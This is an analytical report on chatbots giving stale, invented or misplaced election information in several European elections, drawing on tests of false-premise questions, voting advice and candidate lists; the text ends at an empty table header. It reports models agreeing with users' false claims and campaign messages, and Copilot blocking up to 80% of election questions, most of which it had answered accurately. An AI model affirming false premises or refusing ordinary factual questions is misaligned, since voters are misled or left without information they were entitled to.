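Another problem is that MÖVE's prompts are about what a party answered in a particular year, while a voter wants to know its current position. If a party supported a policy in 2013 and has since turned against it, a model that has learned only the old position gets full marks for the 2013 question but would mislead a voter who asked about the party today.

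### What a clean test would need

A clean test would compare answers about a party's position on the same question before and after a known reversal. Suppose a party agreed with a statement in 2021 and disagrees with it now. The tester asks what the party's position was in 2021 and, in a separate conversation, what it is today. Excluding "neutral" answers, there are four possible pairs of answers.

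| Answer for 2021 | Answer for today | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Agree (right) | Disagree (right) | The model knows about the change |
| Agree (right) | Agree (wrong) | Stale knowledge |
| Disagree (wrong) | Disagree (right) | The model applies the new position to the past, or guesses |
| Disagree (wrong) | Agree (wrong) | Poor recall or guessing |

One question is not enough, because a model that answers "agree" or "disagree" at random would produce the stale pattern a quarter of the time, and a model that always answers "agree" would produce it every time. The test therefore needs reversals from agreement to disagreement and vice versa. It also needs unchanged positions for comparison, like the unchanged places in the Vietnamese province test.

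Testers could also compare models whose cutoffs fall on either side of the change. If older models give the old position, newer ones give the new position, and both do equally well on unchanged positions, the cutoff is a likely cause of the outdated answers. If a newer model still gives the old position, it may have learned both and defaulted to the older one, as some models in the Vietnamese test did.

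*Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a more general version of this idea. It labels stale recall separately from confabulation (invention) and judges both against each model's own cutoff. Llama 2, whose cutoff was September 2022, had 190 cases of stale recall in 3,511 samples. As expected, the five models with later cutoffs had fewer, at most 76 each.

The main obstacle for German parties is finding enough cases where a party reversed its position. The Wahl-O-Mat's statements change from election to election, so testers would have to add reversals documented in manifestos, party conference decisions or parliamentary votes. They would also need the date of each reversal, because one that happened after a model's training cutoff tests something different from one covered in its training text.

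### The state elections of September 2024

AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit that investigates automated systems, instead asked chatbots the kinds of questions that voters might ask about the elections in Thuringia and Saxony on 1 September 2024 and in Brandenburg three weeks later. AlgorithmWatch's *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections* describes 817 prompts on 14 topics, from voting dates to candidates' positions, and 598,717 responses collected between 29 July and 30 September. The models are now long out of date, but the study is still one of the largest of its kind.

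GPT-3.5 gave inaccurate answers about 30% of the time and GPT-4o about 14%. Google's Gemini gave inaccurate answers 45% of the time before the first two elections and 60% before the third. Microsoft Copilot, which could search the web, made clear factual errors in about 5–10% of the answers it gave.

Outdated information was a consistent problem in both GPT models, and their answers did not always make clear that it was old. AlgorithmWatch does not give the share of errors that came from outdated information, and its categories would have made this hard to work out. The interim report, *Chatbots are still spreading falsehoods* (Marsh, 2024), lists categories such as "inaccurate", "incomplete" and "biased", but none for outdated answers. An answer with polling figures labelled as old, and no newer ones, counted as incomplete. An old claim presented as current would presumably have counted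 as inaccurate, along with pure inventions.

Sahra Wagenknecht, a former leading figure in the Left party, founded BSW in January 2024, three months after GPT-4o's cutoff. The party later won between about 12% and 16% of the vote in each of the three states. The models had little information about BSW, and some of their answers contained invented names for it. Those names were not out-of-date information, though the cutoff probably contributed to the errors. Later research has also tested models' answers about BSW when they are given documents about the party.

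In answers about candidates, the models sometimes merged several people with the same name into one. Newer training text would not necessarily prevent this error.

### Blocked questions and developer access

Copilot blocked about 35% of the questions in August and about 80% by the end of the study, after AlgorithmWatch had reported its findings to the companies. If 5–10% of its answers were wrong throughout, wrong answers would have fallen from between three and seven per 100 questions to one or two. Voters would also have lost more than 40 answers per 100 questions, most of them accurate.

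Copilot often refused questions about election procedures, but it refused some prompts about parties or candidates only 2% of the time. Information about parties and candidates was more likely to have changed during the campaign than information about procedures, which was the same for everyone and easy to look up.

The error rates for the four models are not directly comparable because AlgorithmWatch accessed the models in different ways. It collected Copilot's answers from the chatbot, but technical restrictions forced it to use the developer interface (API) for Gemini and the GPT models. Programmers use an API to build a model into their own software. A model accessed this way can have different settings and instructions from the chatbot, and may lack its safeguards or search function.

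The difference was greatest for Gemini. In a browser, it blocked election questions so effectively that ordinary users would rarely have seen the errors. Google told AlgorithmWatch that it could not reproduce the answers in its app or on its website. The 45–60% error rate is therefore an estimate of what a company might have got if it had built Gemini into its own product, and is weak evidence of what voters saw in Google's chatbot. AlgorithmWatch was still concerned that Google had not applied the same safeguards to the API, since voters could encounter the errors in other products.

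### Questions with a false premise

A voter who missed a party's change of policy might ask why the party still supports the old policy. To answer well, an assistant has to notice that the premise is wrong and say so, or at least admit that it does not know.

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested language models' knowledge of four parties' positions in the Wahl-O-Mat for the European election of June 2024: the Left, the Social Democrats, the Christian Democrats and the far-right AfD. For each position they asked two direct questions, one with a true claim and one with its opposite. For example, they asked whether it was true that the AfD favoured permanent border controls between EU countries, and whether it was true that it did not.

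They then put the false claim into loaded questions, such as whether voters resented the AfD's opposition to border controls. The AfD in fact supported them. Llama confirmed the false claim by replying that there were signs that many voters were angry about the AfD's opposition.

The researchers asked every question three times and read the answers themselves, with help from other annotators for the loaded questions. An answer counted as a rejection if it corrected the premise or said that the model lacked the necessary knowledge.

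| Model | Direct, true claim: correct | Direct, false claim: correct | Loaded: accepted premise | Loaded: rejected premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 63.6% | 41.4% | 38.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1% | 43.1% | 64.1% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.7% | 50.2% | 31.3% | 20.7% |

The remaining answers to the loaded questions were too vague to classify as either.

Direct questions can overestimate a model's knowledge if they cover only true claims. Mistral scored 80% on the true claims, but it also failed to deny 57% of the false ones, so many of its correct answers probably came from a tendency to say yes. Llama did about as well as chance on both kinds.

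GPT-4o corrected the user more often when it had the relevant knowledge, but still often failed to. When it answered all six direct questions about a position correctly, it rejected the false premise all three times in 53% of cases. When it answered at most one correctly, it accepted the premise all three times in 85% of cases. In between, when its answers suggested uncertainty, it often accepted the premise instead of responding that it did not know.

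This matters for out-of-date answers because a model that has firmly learned a party's old position has no basis for correcting a voter who assumes the same one. The study does not measure this directly, since the researchers created the false claims by reversing the parties' current positions, whether or not a party had ever held the opposite view. GPT-4o rejected false claims about the AfD unusually often, even when its knowledge was weak, so results for one party may not apply to another.

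Lachenmaier and colleagues discuss the knowledge cutoff as a limitation. The three models came out in April and May 2024, and the parties may have given their Wahl-O-Mat answers after the training text ended. Some wrong answers to the direct questions, especially Llama's, could therefore come from missing information rather than poor recall.

The researchers consider this only a superficial problem, because they wanted to know how models respond to a false premise, whatever the reason for a gap in their knowledge. A model without information about a party's latest position can still say so. In one of the study's examples, GPT-4o came close to this by correcting the premise and telling the user how old its information was. When asked whether voters had discovered that the Christian Democrats wanted to replace the euro with a national currency, it replied that the party had supported no official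 plans to do so as of the model's October 2023 cutoff.

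## Hungary 2026, where chatbots named parties that were not standing

The German tests leave it unclear how many wrong answers came from outdated information. Outdated answers are easier to identify in Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026, because some parties that had competed in earlier elections did not stand. An assistant that suggested one of them was giving outdated advice.

### The new line-up of parties

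Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, had governed Hungary since 2010. Its main rival in 2026 was Tisza, led by Péter Magyar. EDMO's *The Endgame for Hungary* (2026), a briefing that draws on Hungarian fact-checkers' work, calls this the toughest challenge Fidesz had faced since taking power.

Tisza had risen in about two years. Magyar became widely known in February 2024, when he criticised his own party, Fidesz, in an online interview. *Heavy use of AI increases tensions in Hungary's upcoming election* dates Tisza's start as an opposition party to March 2024. In the European election that June, Tisza won about 30% of the vote and came second to Fidesz.

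Some older opposition parties then decided not to stand. Momentum, a liberal party with seats in parliament, announced its decision in June 2025. The official campaign began on 21 February 2026, and only five parties registered national lists: Fidesz, Tisza, the centre-left Democratic Coalition (DK), the far-right Mi Hazánk ("Our Homeland") and the satirical Two-Tailed Dog Party (MKKP). Hungarians have one vote for a list and another for a local candidate, and a party needs 5% of the list vote to win list seats.

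The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a Berlin-based campaign group, tested the free versions of ChatGPT and Gemini three weeks before the vote. Its report does not name the underlying models. OpenAI lists a knowledge cutoff of September 2024 for GPT-5 and August 2025 for GPT-5.2, and Google lists January 2025 for Gemini 3, so the tested models' training data probably ended within that range.

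| Change | Date | Cutoff September 2024 | Cutoff January 2025 | Cutoff August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magyar's interview | February 2024 | 7 months earlier | 11 months earlier | 18 months earlier |
| Tisza comes second in the European election | June 2024 | 3 months earlier | 7 months earlier | 14 months earlier |
| Momentum withdraws | June 2025 | After cutoff | After cutoff | 2 months earlier |
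| National lists become final | March 2026 | After cutoff | After cutoff | After cutoff |

A model with any of these cutoffs could have learned that Tisza existed and was popular, but it would have needed a search to find the final list of parties. Only the newest model could have learned from its training text that Momentum had withdrawn, and that text would have included just two months of coverage of the withdrawal.

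### How Liberties tested the chatbots

Liberties' *Should AI Tell You Who to Vote For?* (2026) describes a test using profiles of five invented voters, each of whom agreed with one party on everything. Voksmonitor, a Hungarian voting advice application, supplied the parties' positions on its draft questionnaire of 16 March, and the researchers used these to write the profiles. They gave the profiles to ChatGPT on 23 March and to Gemini on 24 March, using a Hungarian language setting and internet location and a clean session for each test.

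The researchers used two prompts. The first began by explaining that the user wanted to vote in the upcoming elections but was unsure whom to support. It then listed the user's views and asked for advice. The second listed the same views and asked what percentage of them matched each party. With ten repetitions of each combination, this gave

5 profiles × 2 chatbots × 2 prompts × 10 repetitions = 200 answers.

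Liberties published the results for the Tisza and Fidesz profiles on 7 April, five days before the election. The table shows how many of the ten answers to the first prompt had each feature.

| Answers out of ten | ChatGPT, Tisza profile | ChatGPT, Fidesz profile | Gemini, Tisza profile | Gemini, Fidesz profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the matching party first | 0 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Mentioned Tisza | 2 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
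| Discussed parties that were not standing | 10 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

Gemini recommended Fidesz outright to the voter with the Fidesz profile. In the other three cases, the chatbots did not tell the user whom to vote for, but their analyses still pointed towards certain parties, sometimes after an initial refusal to choose for the user.

ChatGPT named DK as the closest match in half of its answers to the Tisza profile, and also mentioned Momentum. DK was a risky suggestion because polls consistently gave it little chance of reaching 5%. Arning (2026) warned in *2026 Hungarian Elections and AI* that voters with Tisza's views could waste their votes by following such advice.

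The second prompt produced a different pattern. The next table shows how often each chatbot gave each of the five parties a percentage. Liberties combined the Tisza and Fidesz profiles for these figures, so each figure appears to be a share of 20 answers.

| Party | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Tisza | 0% | 90% |
| Fidesz | 90% | 95% |
| DK | 90% | 100% |
| Mi Hazánk | 70% | 45% |
| MKKP | 5% | 40% |

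ChatGPT declined to give percentages in 10% of cases. In all the others, it included parties that were not standing. It matched the Tisza profile most closely with DK or Momentum. Gemini gave Momentum a percentage every time.

The match percentages were unstable. ChatGPT once gave the same Fidesz profile a 25–35% match with the Socialists (MSZP), who had no national list, and another time a 60–70% match. Gemini sometimes placed almost all the opposition parties at the same distance from that profile, although those parties disagree widely with one another. A voting advice application compares answers question by question, so identical answers always produce the same score.

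Liberties published the full report on all five profiles on 21 July, according to MLex's *ChatGPT, Gemini need stronger electoral prompt safeguards, EU campaigners say* (2026). The broader results were similar. Simon's *What Happens When AI Gives You Voting Advice?* reports that both chatbots often failed to pick the matching party, though they usually recognised the Fidesz profile. The lists of parties changed between repetitions, and the answers almost never discussed tactical voting, local contests or possible coalitions. GMX's *AI chatbots give 'inaccurate and unreliable' voting advice* adds that 96% of the answers mentioned parties that were not on the national ballot.

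### What ten answers can establish

ChatGPT mentioned Tisza in two of its ten answers to the Tisza profile, but ten answers are too few to estimate its true rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%, so ChatGPT may have mentioned Tisza to such voters almost never or about half the time.

ChatGPT put Tisza first in none of its ten answers, but with so small a sample the true rate could be as high as 31%.

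The April and July figures for this result differ slightly. In April, Liberties reported that ChatGPT had never put Tisza first. In July, GMX reported that it had failed to recommend the party in 90% of cases, which implies one success in ten. Marton (2026) put the success rate at no more than one in ten in the Norwegian news report *Ga ChatGPT valgvinnerens politikk*. The researchers may have reclassified a single answer.

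That one answer affects how strong the comparison with Fidesz is. If ChatGPT recognised both profiles equally well, a gap of five to zero or larger would arise by chance about 3% of the time. A gap of five to one would do so 14% of the time, which is too often to rule chance out. The evidence for Gemini is much stronger, since a gap of ten to one would arise by chance about once in 8,400 tests.

The finding that chatbots named parties that were not standing is also firm. Such parties appeared in 38 of the 40 answers in the first table, which gives an interval of roughly 83% to 99%.

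These intervals cover only the variation between repeated answers to the same prompts, not how answers might change with another wording, on another day or on a paid account. Liberties calls its findings indicative and notes that it tested few models and profiles and did not test mobile phones.

### Parties that had withdrawn

Outdated training data explains well why chatbots presented Momentum as a choice in 2026. The party had been a real option at earlier elections, and training text that ended before June 2025 would have contained no reason to leave it out.

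Liberties' figures probably overstate how often this misled anyone. The researchers counted any answer that included a party that was not standing, even if the party appeared only in passing, as in Gemini's answers to the Fidesz profile. In Gemini's answers to the Tisza profile, such parties took up a significant part of the analysis every time.

The second prompt is also weaker evidence than the first. It asked about "each party" without mentioning an election, and Momentum still existed as a party. A percentage for Momentum was therefore a reasonable reply, though of little use to someone choosing how to vote. The first prompt did mention the upcoming elections, so an assistant should have checked who was standing.

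### Why the chatbots missed Tisza

The answers about Tisza are harder to explain, because the party's rise began before all the likely cutoffs. Gemini clearly had information about Tisza, since it gave the party a percentage in 90% of its answers to the second prompt. It also mentioned Tisza in seven of ten answers to the Tisza profile, but put it first only once. Its answers resemble Hungarian politics in early 2025, when Tisza was already strong and Momentum had not yet withdrawn, which fits a cutoff of January 2025.

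ChatGPT's answers look older, as if they described the parties of 2023. It gave Tisza no percentage in 20 answers. Cheng and colleagues found that a model's knowledge can lag behind its cutoff in this way.

In *Orbán Viktor felé terelte a magyarokat a mesterséges intelligencia*, an article in the Hungarian daily Népszava, Rónay (2026) favours this kind of explanation over a bias towards Orbán. The models could learn about Fidesz from some fifteen years of government statements, news and analysis, but had only a short and recent record of Tisza. Arning leaves the cause open and sees no sign that the companies deliberately favoured Fidesz. GMX reports that Liberties considered other causes, including moderation systems and weaknesses in language processing.

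A model that still ranks Tisza as a tiny party has outdated information. A model whose training text identifies Tisza as the main opposition party but says little about its policies has incomplete information, and may choose a party whose policies the text covers better. Germany's BSW posed a similar problem in 2024. Newer training text would reduce both kinds of error.

Tisza's policies may also have been hard to learn because the party avoided some divisive subjects. In 2025, for example, Magyar did not take a clear side when the government tried to ban the Budapest Pride march. Tisza did not publish its full programme until early 2026, after the likely cutoffs. If a voter has firm views on a subject that a party has avoided, even an up-to-date assistant might find that another party is a better match.

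False accounts of Tisza's policies were also circulating. In September 2025 a pro-government outlet published a 600-page document presented as Tisza's official programme. Tisza denied this at once, and there were credible signs that AI had written the text, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Its invented promises included extra taxes on pets, and EDMO reports that every household received a tabloid about them despite a court ruling. The document appeared after the chatbots' likely training cutoffs, so it could have affected their answers only through search. There is no evidence that it did, and any resulting error would have come from false information rather than out-of-date information.

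The comparison between the two profiles may also be unfair to the chatbots because several opposition parties competed for voters who wanted closer ties with the EU, while fewer parties held positions close to those of Fidesz. Suppose DK agreed with Tisza on 80% of the questionnaire, and the party closest to Fidesz agreed with it on 50%. A chatbot with equally good information about every party would then mistake a Tisza voter for a DK voter more often than it mistook a Fidesz voter for a supporter of any other party. Voksmonitor's own scores for each profile would show how large this effect was.

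### Whether the chatbots searched

Liberties does not report whether the chatbots searched the web, so it is impossible to tell whether they answered from memory or from web pages, or at which step an answer went wrong.

Free assistants could search for Hungarian politics at the time. Between June 2025 and April 2026, the Media and Journalism Research Center (MJRC) put 20 questions about Hungary, in thousands of wordings, to the free versions of ten assistants. MJRC's *AI Information Map* shows that ChatGPT gave about 13 sources per answer. Tisza's website was among the five most cited sources in answers to political questions in Hungarian, with 3.4% of citations. MJRC did not check whether the answers were accurate.

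Its questions were about what was happening in Hungary, which encourages a model to search. Liberties' prompts consisted mostly of the user's opinions and did not name a party, so a model could more easily have answered them from its own reasoning, without searching. ChatGPT's answers suggest that it usually didn't search, since almost any recent page about the election would have mentioned Tisza. If it did search, it ignored much of what it found.

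A fairly simple follow-up test could separate these possibilities. Researchers could run the same profiles with search on and off, then repeat both runs with the names of the five parties in the prompt. If ChatGPT identified the Tisza profile with the names but without search, it had information about the party's policies but did not produce the party's name unprompted. If it still chose DK, it probably lacked information about those policies or could not tell the two parties apart.

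### Prominence and the Dutch test

Chatbots might also favour parties because their training text mentions them often. If so, they would make errors even about parties that have not changed. The satirical party MKKP had also stood in 2018 and 2022, so outdated information would still have placed it on the ballot, yet ChatGPT gave it a percentage in only 5% of answers. Low prominence fits this result better than outdated information does, although the models may also have left MKKP out because it is satirical.

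For Tisza, the two explanations overlap. By March 2026 the party was as prominent as any in Hungary, so a model drawing on current news coverage would have put it near the top. It was obscure only in older text. A preference for prominent parties therefore hurts a new party most when the model relies on out-of-date text to determine which parties are prominent.

A Dutch test from the previous autumn helps separate the two, because many of the parties that chatbots missed there were old. Before the general election of 29 October 2025, the Dutch Data Protection Authority compared chatbots with StemWijzer and Kieskompas, two established voting advice applications. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Mistral and Grok with 1,500 invented voter profiles, according to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025).

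The far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA came first in more than 56% of cases, whatever the voter's views, and in over 80% for one chatbot. DutchNews.nl (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. In their summary of the results, de León, Votta and colleagues add that four other parties hardly appeared, even when a voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

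Out-of-date information cannot explain much of this. Of the four nearly invisible parties, the Christian Democrats (CDA) have existed since 1980 and the Calvinist SGP since 1918. GroenLinks-PvdA did well with chatbots even though it had fought its first general election as an alliance only in 2023.

Prominence alone does not explain the Dutch results either. The centre-right VVD had led the government from 2010 to 2024 and received heavy coverage, but the chatbots seldom put it first. They also seldom chose the centrist D66, which won the most votes eight days after the authority published its findings. The authority said the chatbots directed users with any right-wing or left-wing preference to one of the two leading parties. This suggests that chatbots turn a list of views into a rough position on the left or right and then name the best-known party at that end.

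Something similar may have happened in Hungary. A chatbot that read the Tisza profile as "opposed to Orbán" could have named DK, long one of his most outspoken opponents, without comparing the individual positions. More recent training text would not necessarily fix this. The chatbot might instead name Tisza for every voter who opposes Fidesz, including those who agree with DK. Liberties' profile for DK would be a good test of this in future elections.

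### Questions built on campaign claims

In *Before and after the Hungarian elections*, the Hungarian fact-checking site Lakmusz describes a different test it ran a few days before the election. It asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Grok whom to vote for, and included a campaign message from one of the two main parties in each question. In one question, the voter did not want "Brussels" to take away extra monthly pension payments. Lakmusz checked whether the chatbots repeated the misleading part of the message and whether they gave specific voting advice.

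| Chatbot | Errors on Fidesz messages | Errors on Tisza messages |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | None | 1 answer |
| Copilot | None | 5 answers |
| Gemini | Half of the answers | 1 answer |
| Grok | 5 of 8 answers | 1 answer |

Copilot did worse on Tisza's messages, while Gemini and Grok did worse on Fidesz's. The results therefore do not show that chatbots in general favoured either party. With so few questions, the smaller differences could also be due to chance.

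The chatbots made these errors by accepting a current claim in the user's question, much as GPT-4o did in the German test of false premises. Stale knowledge also had little to do with them. A model with fully current information can still make this mistake if it tends to agree with users.

ChatGPT did well in Lakmusz's test only two weeks after it had mostly ignored Tisza in Liberties' test. The two tests measured different things, so their results do not contradict each other. Lakmusz's questions included the election date and a current political dispute, and both may have prompted the chatbot to search. If so, a voter who asks about a specific claim may get a better answer than one who describes their views and asks for a party.

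### Tisza's victory

Tisza won the election with a two-thirds majority of seats, although Lakmusz notes that only 38% of eligible voters voted for its list. Liberties does not claim that the chatbots affected the result, but Simon is concerned that similar errors could matter more in a closer election.

Rónay sees Tisza's victory as proof that political forces were stronger than the chatbots' faulty recommendations. The recommendations did not stop Tisza from winning, but individual voters may still have followed them. Arning points out that nobody knows how many people ask AI systems for political advice.

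Dutch figures give a rough idea of how many people might turn to a chatbot for election advice. In a survey of 1,220 people before the 2025 Dutch election, one in ten said they were likely to ask one about candidates, parties or election issues. De León and colleagues report that this was 17% among people aged 18 to 34 and 6% among those aged 55 and over. Respondents were predicting their own behaviour, and some may have been reluctant to admit that they would ask a chatbot.

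## Wrong leaders and candidates in Britain and the European election

Chatbots in Hungary were wrong about which parties were standing. In Britain and Germany, testers have also found them naming the wrong people. These errors are fairly easy to date, because public records show when someone became a candidate or left office. Some of the errors have little to do with old information.

### The candidates of 2021 in an answer from 2024

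Before the European election of June 2024, the German newsroom Correctiv asked Google Gemini, Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT 3.5 twelve questions, each in German, English and Russian. Marinov reports in *Don’t Bother Asking AI About the EU Elections* that when asked in Russian about the lead candidates of the largest German parties, Copilot named five politicians, none of whom was running. All five had led their parties' campaigns for the federal election of September 2021.

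| Party | Copilot's answer in Russian | Role in the 2021 federal campaign | Lead candidate in the 2024 European election |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | Olaf Scholz | Candidate for chancellor | Katarina Barley |
| Greens | Annalena Baerbock | Candidate for chancellor | Terry Reintke |
| Christian Democrats | Armin Laschet | Candidate for chancellor | Ursula von der Leyen (for the European People's Party) |
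| Free Democrats | Christian Lindner | Lead candidate | Marie-Agnes Strack-Zimmermann |
| Left | Janine Wissler | Joint lead candidate | Martin Schirdewan and Carola Rackete |

Four of the five politicians were still prominent in 2024. Scholz was chancellor, Baerbock and Lindner were ministers, and Wissler was one of the Left's two leaders. Copilot could have produced those names by guessing that each party would put forward its best-known politician. That would not explain Laschet, who had given up the Christian Democrats' leadership in January 2022. A guess based on newer information would have been his successor, Friedrich Merz, who still led the party in 2024. Laschet's name therefore suggests that the answer drew on text from 2021.

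The five people Copilot named were the lead candidates in the previous federal election. None of them had ever been a lead candidate for this one, so the answer had never been true. Voters often get old information this way, because a model that has no names for the coming election can give names from the last one instead.

The same chatbot did much better in German. It correctly named Strack-Zimmermann for the Free Democrats, and for the other parties it said it had not found the lead candidate in the results. Correctiv counted those replies as failures, but they would not have misled anyone. In English, Copilot declined to answer and suggested a Bing search.

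So whether a voter got an outdated answer could depend on the language of the question. The German reply mentions search results, which suggests Copilot looked for current pages. In Russian it may have answered from memory, or it may have found only old pages, since far less is written in Russian about German candidates for the European Parliament. Mykola Makhortykh, the communication researcher at Bern, told Correctiv that a few languages dominate the internet and that companies concentrate on English. Refusals also vary by language. He and Aleksandra Urman found in 2023 that Bard, Gemini's predecessor, refused 90% of the time when they asked about Vladimir Putin in Russian, but answered much more often in English. A safeguard that stops outdated answers in one language may therefore fail in another.

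This is only one question to one chatbot, and Marinov does not report repeated attempts. Another try in Russian might have produced a refusal.

### Office-holders who had already left

Similar errors turned up a year later in assistants that could search the web. In *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a European Broadcasting Union (EBU) study led by the BBC, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity.

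Some answers presented former office-holders as current ones. *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, from the German international broadcaster DW, gives two examples from DW's own questions. One answer named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. Another named Jens Stoltenberg as NATO secretary general, although Mark Rutte had replaced him in October 2024.

The third example is the question "Who is the Pope?". According to RNZ (2025), the Finnish broadcaster Yle got the answer Francis from ChatGPT, and the Dutch broadcasters NOS and NPO got the same answer from Copilot and Gemini. Francis had died in April 2025 and Leo XIV had succeeded him. heise online's *European Broadcasting Union* dates these answers to May, only weeks after Francis's death.

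All of these answers were stale in the strict sense, because each had been right until a known day. They also show how quickly an answer can become outdated. No model on the market in May 2025 could have learned about Leo's election from its training text, so a correct answer required a search. Yet "Who is the Pope?", like a question about who leads a party, contains no date and no hint that anything has changed, and its answer had been the same for twelve years.

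### Old names on a new ballot in Wales

Wales elected its parliament, the Senedd, on 7 May 2026. Shortly before the vote, BBC Wales posed as fictional voters and asked chatbots whom to vote for, who was standing locally and how the voting system worked. Robinson, in *A Scottish Post*, lists six chatbots: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, Meta AI and Grok.

CARE's *AI giving misleading advice on voting* (2026) reports that more than one chatbot named people who were not standing in the constituency, and that even the better lists of candidates were incomplete. Gemini's suggestions included a member of the Senedd who had died in 2025.

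That last error seems to come from out-of-date information. Sitting members usually stand again, so naming the current member is a reasonable guess for a model that has no list of candidates. The guess is wrong if the member has since retired, changed seats or died. If BBC Wales used Gemini 3, whose training text ends in January 2025, the member probably died after that date. A search for the member's name would have revealed the death.

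The other wrong names are harder to classify. The election used 16 new constituencies in place of 40 old ones, so a wrong name could be a real candidate from a neighbouring constituency. Some chatbots also put a town in the wrong constituency. If they gave the town's old Senedd constituency, the answer was out of date. If they gave its House of Commons constituency, they confused two parliaments, and if they gave a neighbouring new one, they used the new boundaries but misplaced the town. CARE and Robinson do not mention which wrong constituencies the chatbots gave.

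The chatbots also gave different voting advice for the same floating voter. ChatGPT suggested Labour or the Welsh nationalist party Plaid Cymru, while Grok suggested Reform UK, a right-wing populist party. Out-of-date information could contribute to this difference, but so could the way each model weighs a voter's views.

### A change that had not happened

Claude made a different kind of error. It described Rhun ap Iorwerth as Plaid Cymru's leader "until recently", when he was still the leader.

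Old information alone would not produce this answer. Ap Iorwerth had led the party since June 2023, so a model with a later cutoff would have been right if it had repeated its training data. A stale answer would have named his predecessor, Adam Price. Claude had the right name but assumed that something had changed since.

Neither account of the BBC's test includes Claude's sources, so the possible explanations for this error are guesses. If the system prompt gives the year as 2026 and the model's information about Plaid Cymru is from 2025, the model may put that information in the past tense. It could also have confused Plaid Cymru with Welsh Labour or the Welsh Conservatives, which both changed leaders in 2024. Or it may have found an old article about Price's resignation and applied it to the wrong man. In that case, an outdated page would have contributed to the error, even though the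 claim was never true.

A wrongly assumed change is the opposite of a stale answer, and efforts to prevent one can cause the other. Suppose that a share p of party leaders have changed since a model's information was collected, and that the model assumes a change in a share d of its answers, without knowing which leaders really left. Counting an answer as right if it gets this one point right, the share of wrong answers is

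p(1 − d) + (1 − p)d = p + d(1 − 2p).

The first term covers real changes that the model misses, and the second those it wrongly assumes. With p = 25%, a model that never assumes a change is wrong 25% of the time. If it assumes a change in a fifth of its answers, stale answers fall to 20%, but wrongly assumed changes add 15%, for a total of 35%. Assuming changes at random makes the total worse whenever fewer than half of the leaders have changed, as is nearly always true a year or two after the cutoff.

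The formula does not apply to a model that gives the name with a date, such as "he was the leader in mid-2025, and I have not checked since". That answer is right in both cases. "Until recently" is a problem because it implies that he is no longer the leader, when the model does not know whether he is.

Testers can easily overlook this error if they ask only about leaders who have been replaced, because a model that always assumes a change will look well informed. They also need to ask about leaders who have stayed.

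The harm to a voter is similar either way. Someone who likes ap Iorwerth might stop supporting Plaid Cymru because of a resignation that never happened.

### Right about the new voting system

CARE reports that every chatbot in the BBC's test described the Senedd's new voting system accurately. This fits poorly with the simple explanation that models repeat whatever most of their training text contains.

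From 1999 to 2021, Welsh voters had two votes, one for a constituency member and one for a regional list. In 2026 they had a single vote, in constituencies that each elected six members from lists. A 2024 law made this change, so about 25 years of articles, leaflets and encyclopedia entries described the old system, and about two years of text described the new one. In the Vietnamese test, many models that had likewise seen much more text about the old system gave the old answer even though they had learned about the reform.

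One difference is that BBC Wales asked about a particular election, while the plain questions in the Vietnamese test did not mention a date or the reform. Naming an election may lead a model to search or to favor newer text. The answer to the BBC's question was also easy to find, because it was the same throughout Wales and official bodies had good reason to explain it.

The chatbots did worse on the new constituencies, which came from the same reform. The boundary commission published drafts in 2024 and the final map in March 2025, so a model with a cutoff of January 2025 could have learned the new voting rules but only a draft of the map. Candidates became final only in April 2026, after the cutoff of any model then in use. The chatbots' record therefore fits the dates quite well, if the amount of old text matters less than whether a model has seen, or can easily find, a clear account of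 the change. Another possible explanation is that local details are harder to recall and look up than national rules, regardless of their age.

### The Scottish test by Demos

Scotland elected its parliament on the same day as Wales. For *Electoral Hallucinations* (2026), Demos, a London think tank, tested ChatGPT, Google Gemini, Google AI Overviews, Grok and Replika. AI Overviews are the summaries Google shows above its search results, and Replika is a chatbot that people mostly use for company. Robinson reports that Demos asked each service 75 questions about three real constituencies on 27 March 2026.

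Local Government Lawyer's *Thinktank urges Government to close regulatory gap on “unreliable” AI services* reports that 34.1% of the answers contained factual errors. Robinson breaks this down into 25.3% that were partly accurate and 8.75% that were entirely inaccurate. Another 55.6% were fully accurate, and the remaining tenth or so were presumably refusals and answers without factual content.

The figure of 75 questions does not match the error rates. Grok's rate was 8.97%, but 6 errors out of 75 would be 8% and 7 would be 9.33%. The only number of answers up to 100 that gives 8.97% is 78, with 7 errors, and the rates for Replika, ChatGPT and Gemini also fit 78. That could mean each constituency had 26 questions instead of 25.

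Four services with 78 answers each make 312, and five would make 390. Between those two numbers, only a total of 320 fits all the published overall percentages. That leaves eight answers for AI Overviews, which is plausible because Google does not show an overview for every search.

| Service | Published error rate | Answers with errors, worked out from the rates |
|---|---|---|
| Replika | 56.4% | 44 of 78 |
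| ChatGPT | 46.2% | 36 of 78 |
| Gemini | 21.8% | 17 of 78 |
| Grok | 8.97% | 7 of 78 |
| Google AI Overviews | Not in Robinson's summary | 5 of 8 |
| All | 34.1% | 109 of 320 |

The overall error rate depends heavily on Replika, which produced 40% of the faulty answers. Without Replika, the rate would be 27% (65 of 242). The 95% confidence intervals are about 36–57% for ChatGPT and 4–17% for Grok, so the difference between them is too large to be chance. Five of the eight answers from AI Overviews were faulty, but eight answers are too few to judge its accuracy well.

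Grok's good result is surprising because in Hungary it often repeated the misleading campaign claims in Lakmusz's questions. But Demos asked about constituencies, and a model that searches thoroughly could answer such questions well and still accept a false premise.

### Stale, invented and misplaced errors

Accounts of the Demos report describe six specific errors of different kinds. Some are "misplaced", meaning they are true of another election or place.

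| Error | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|
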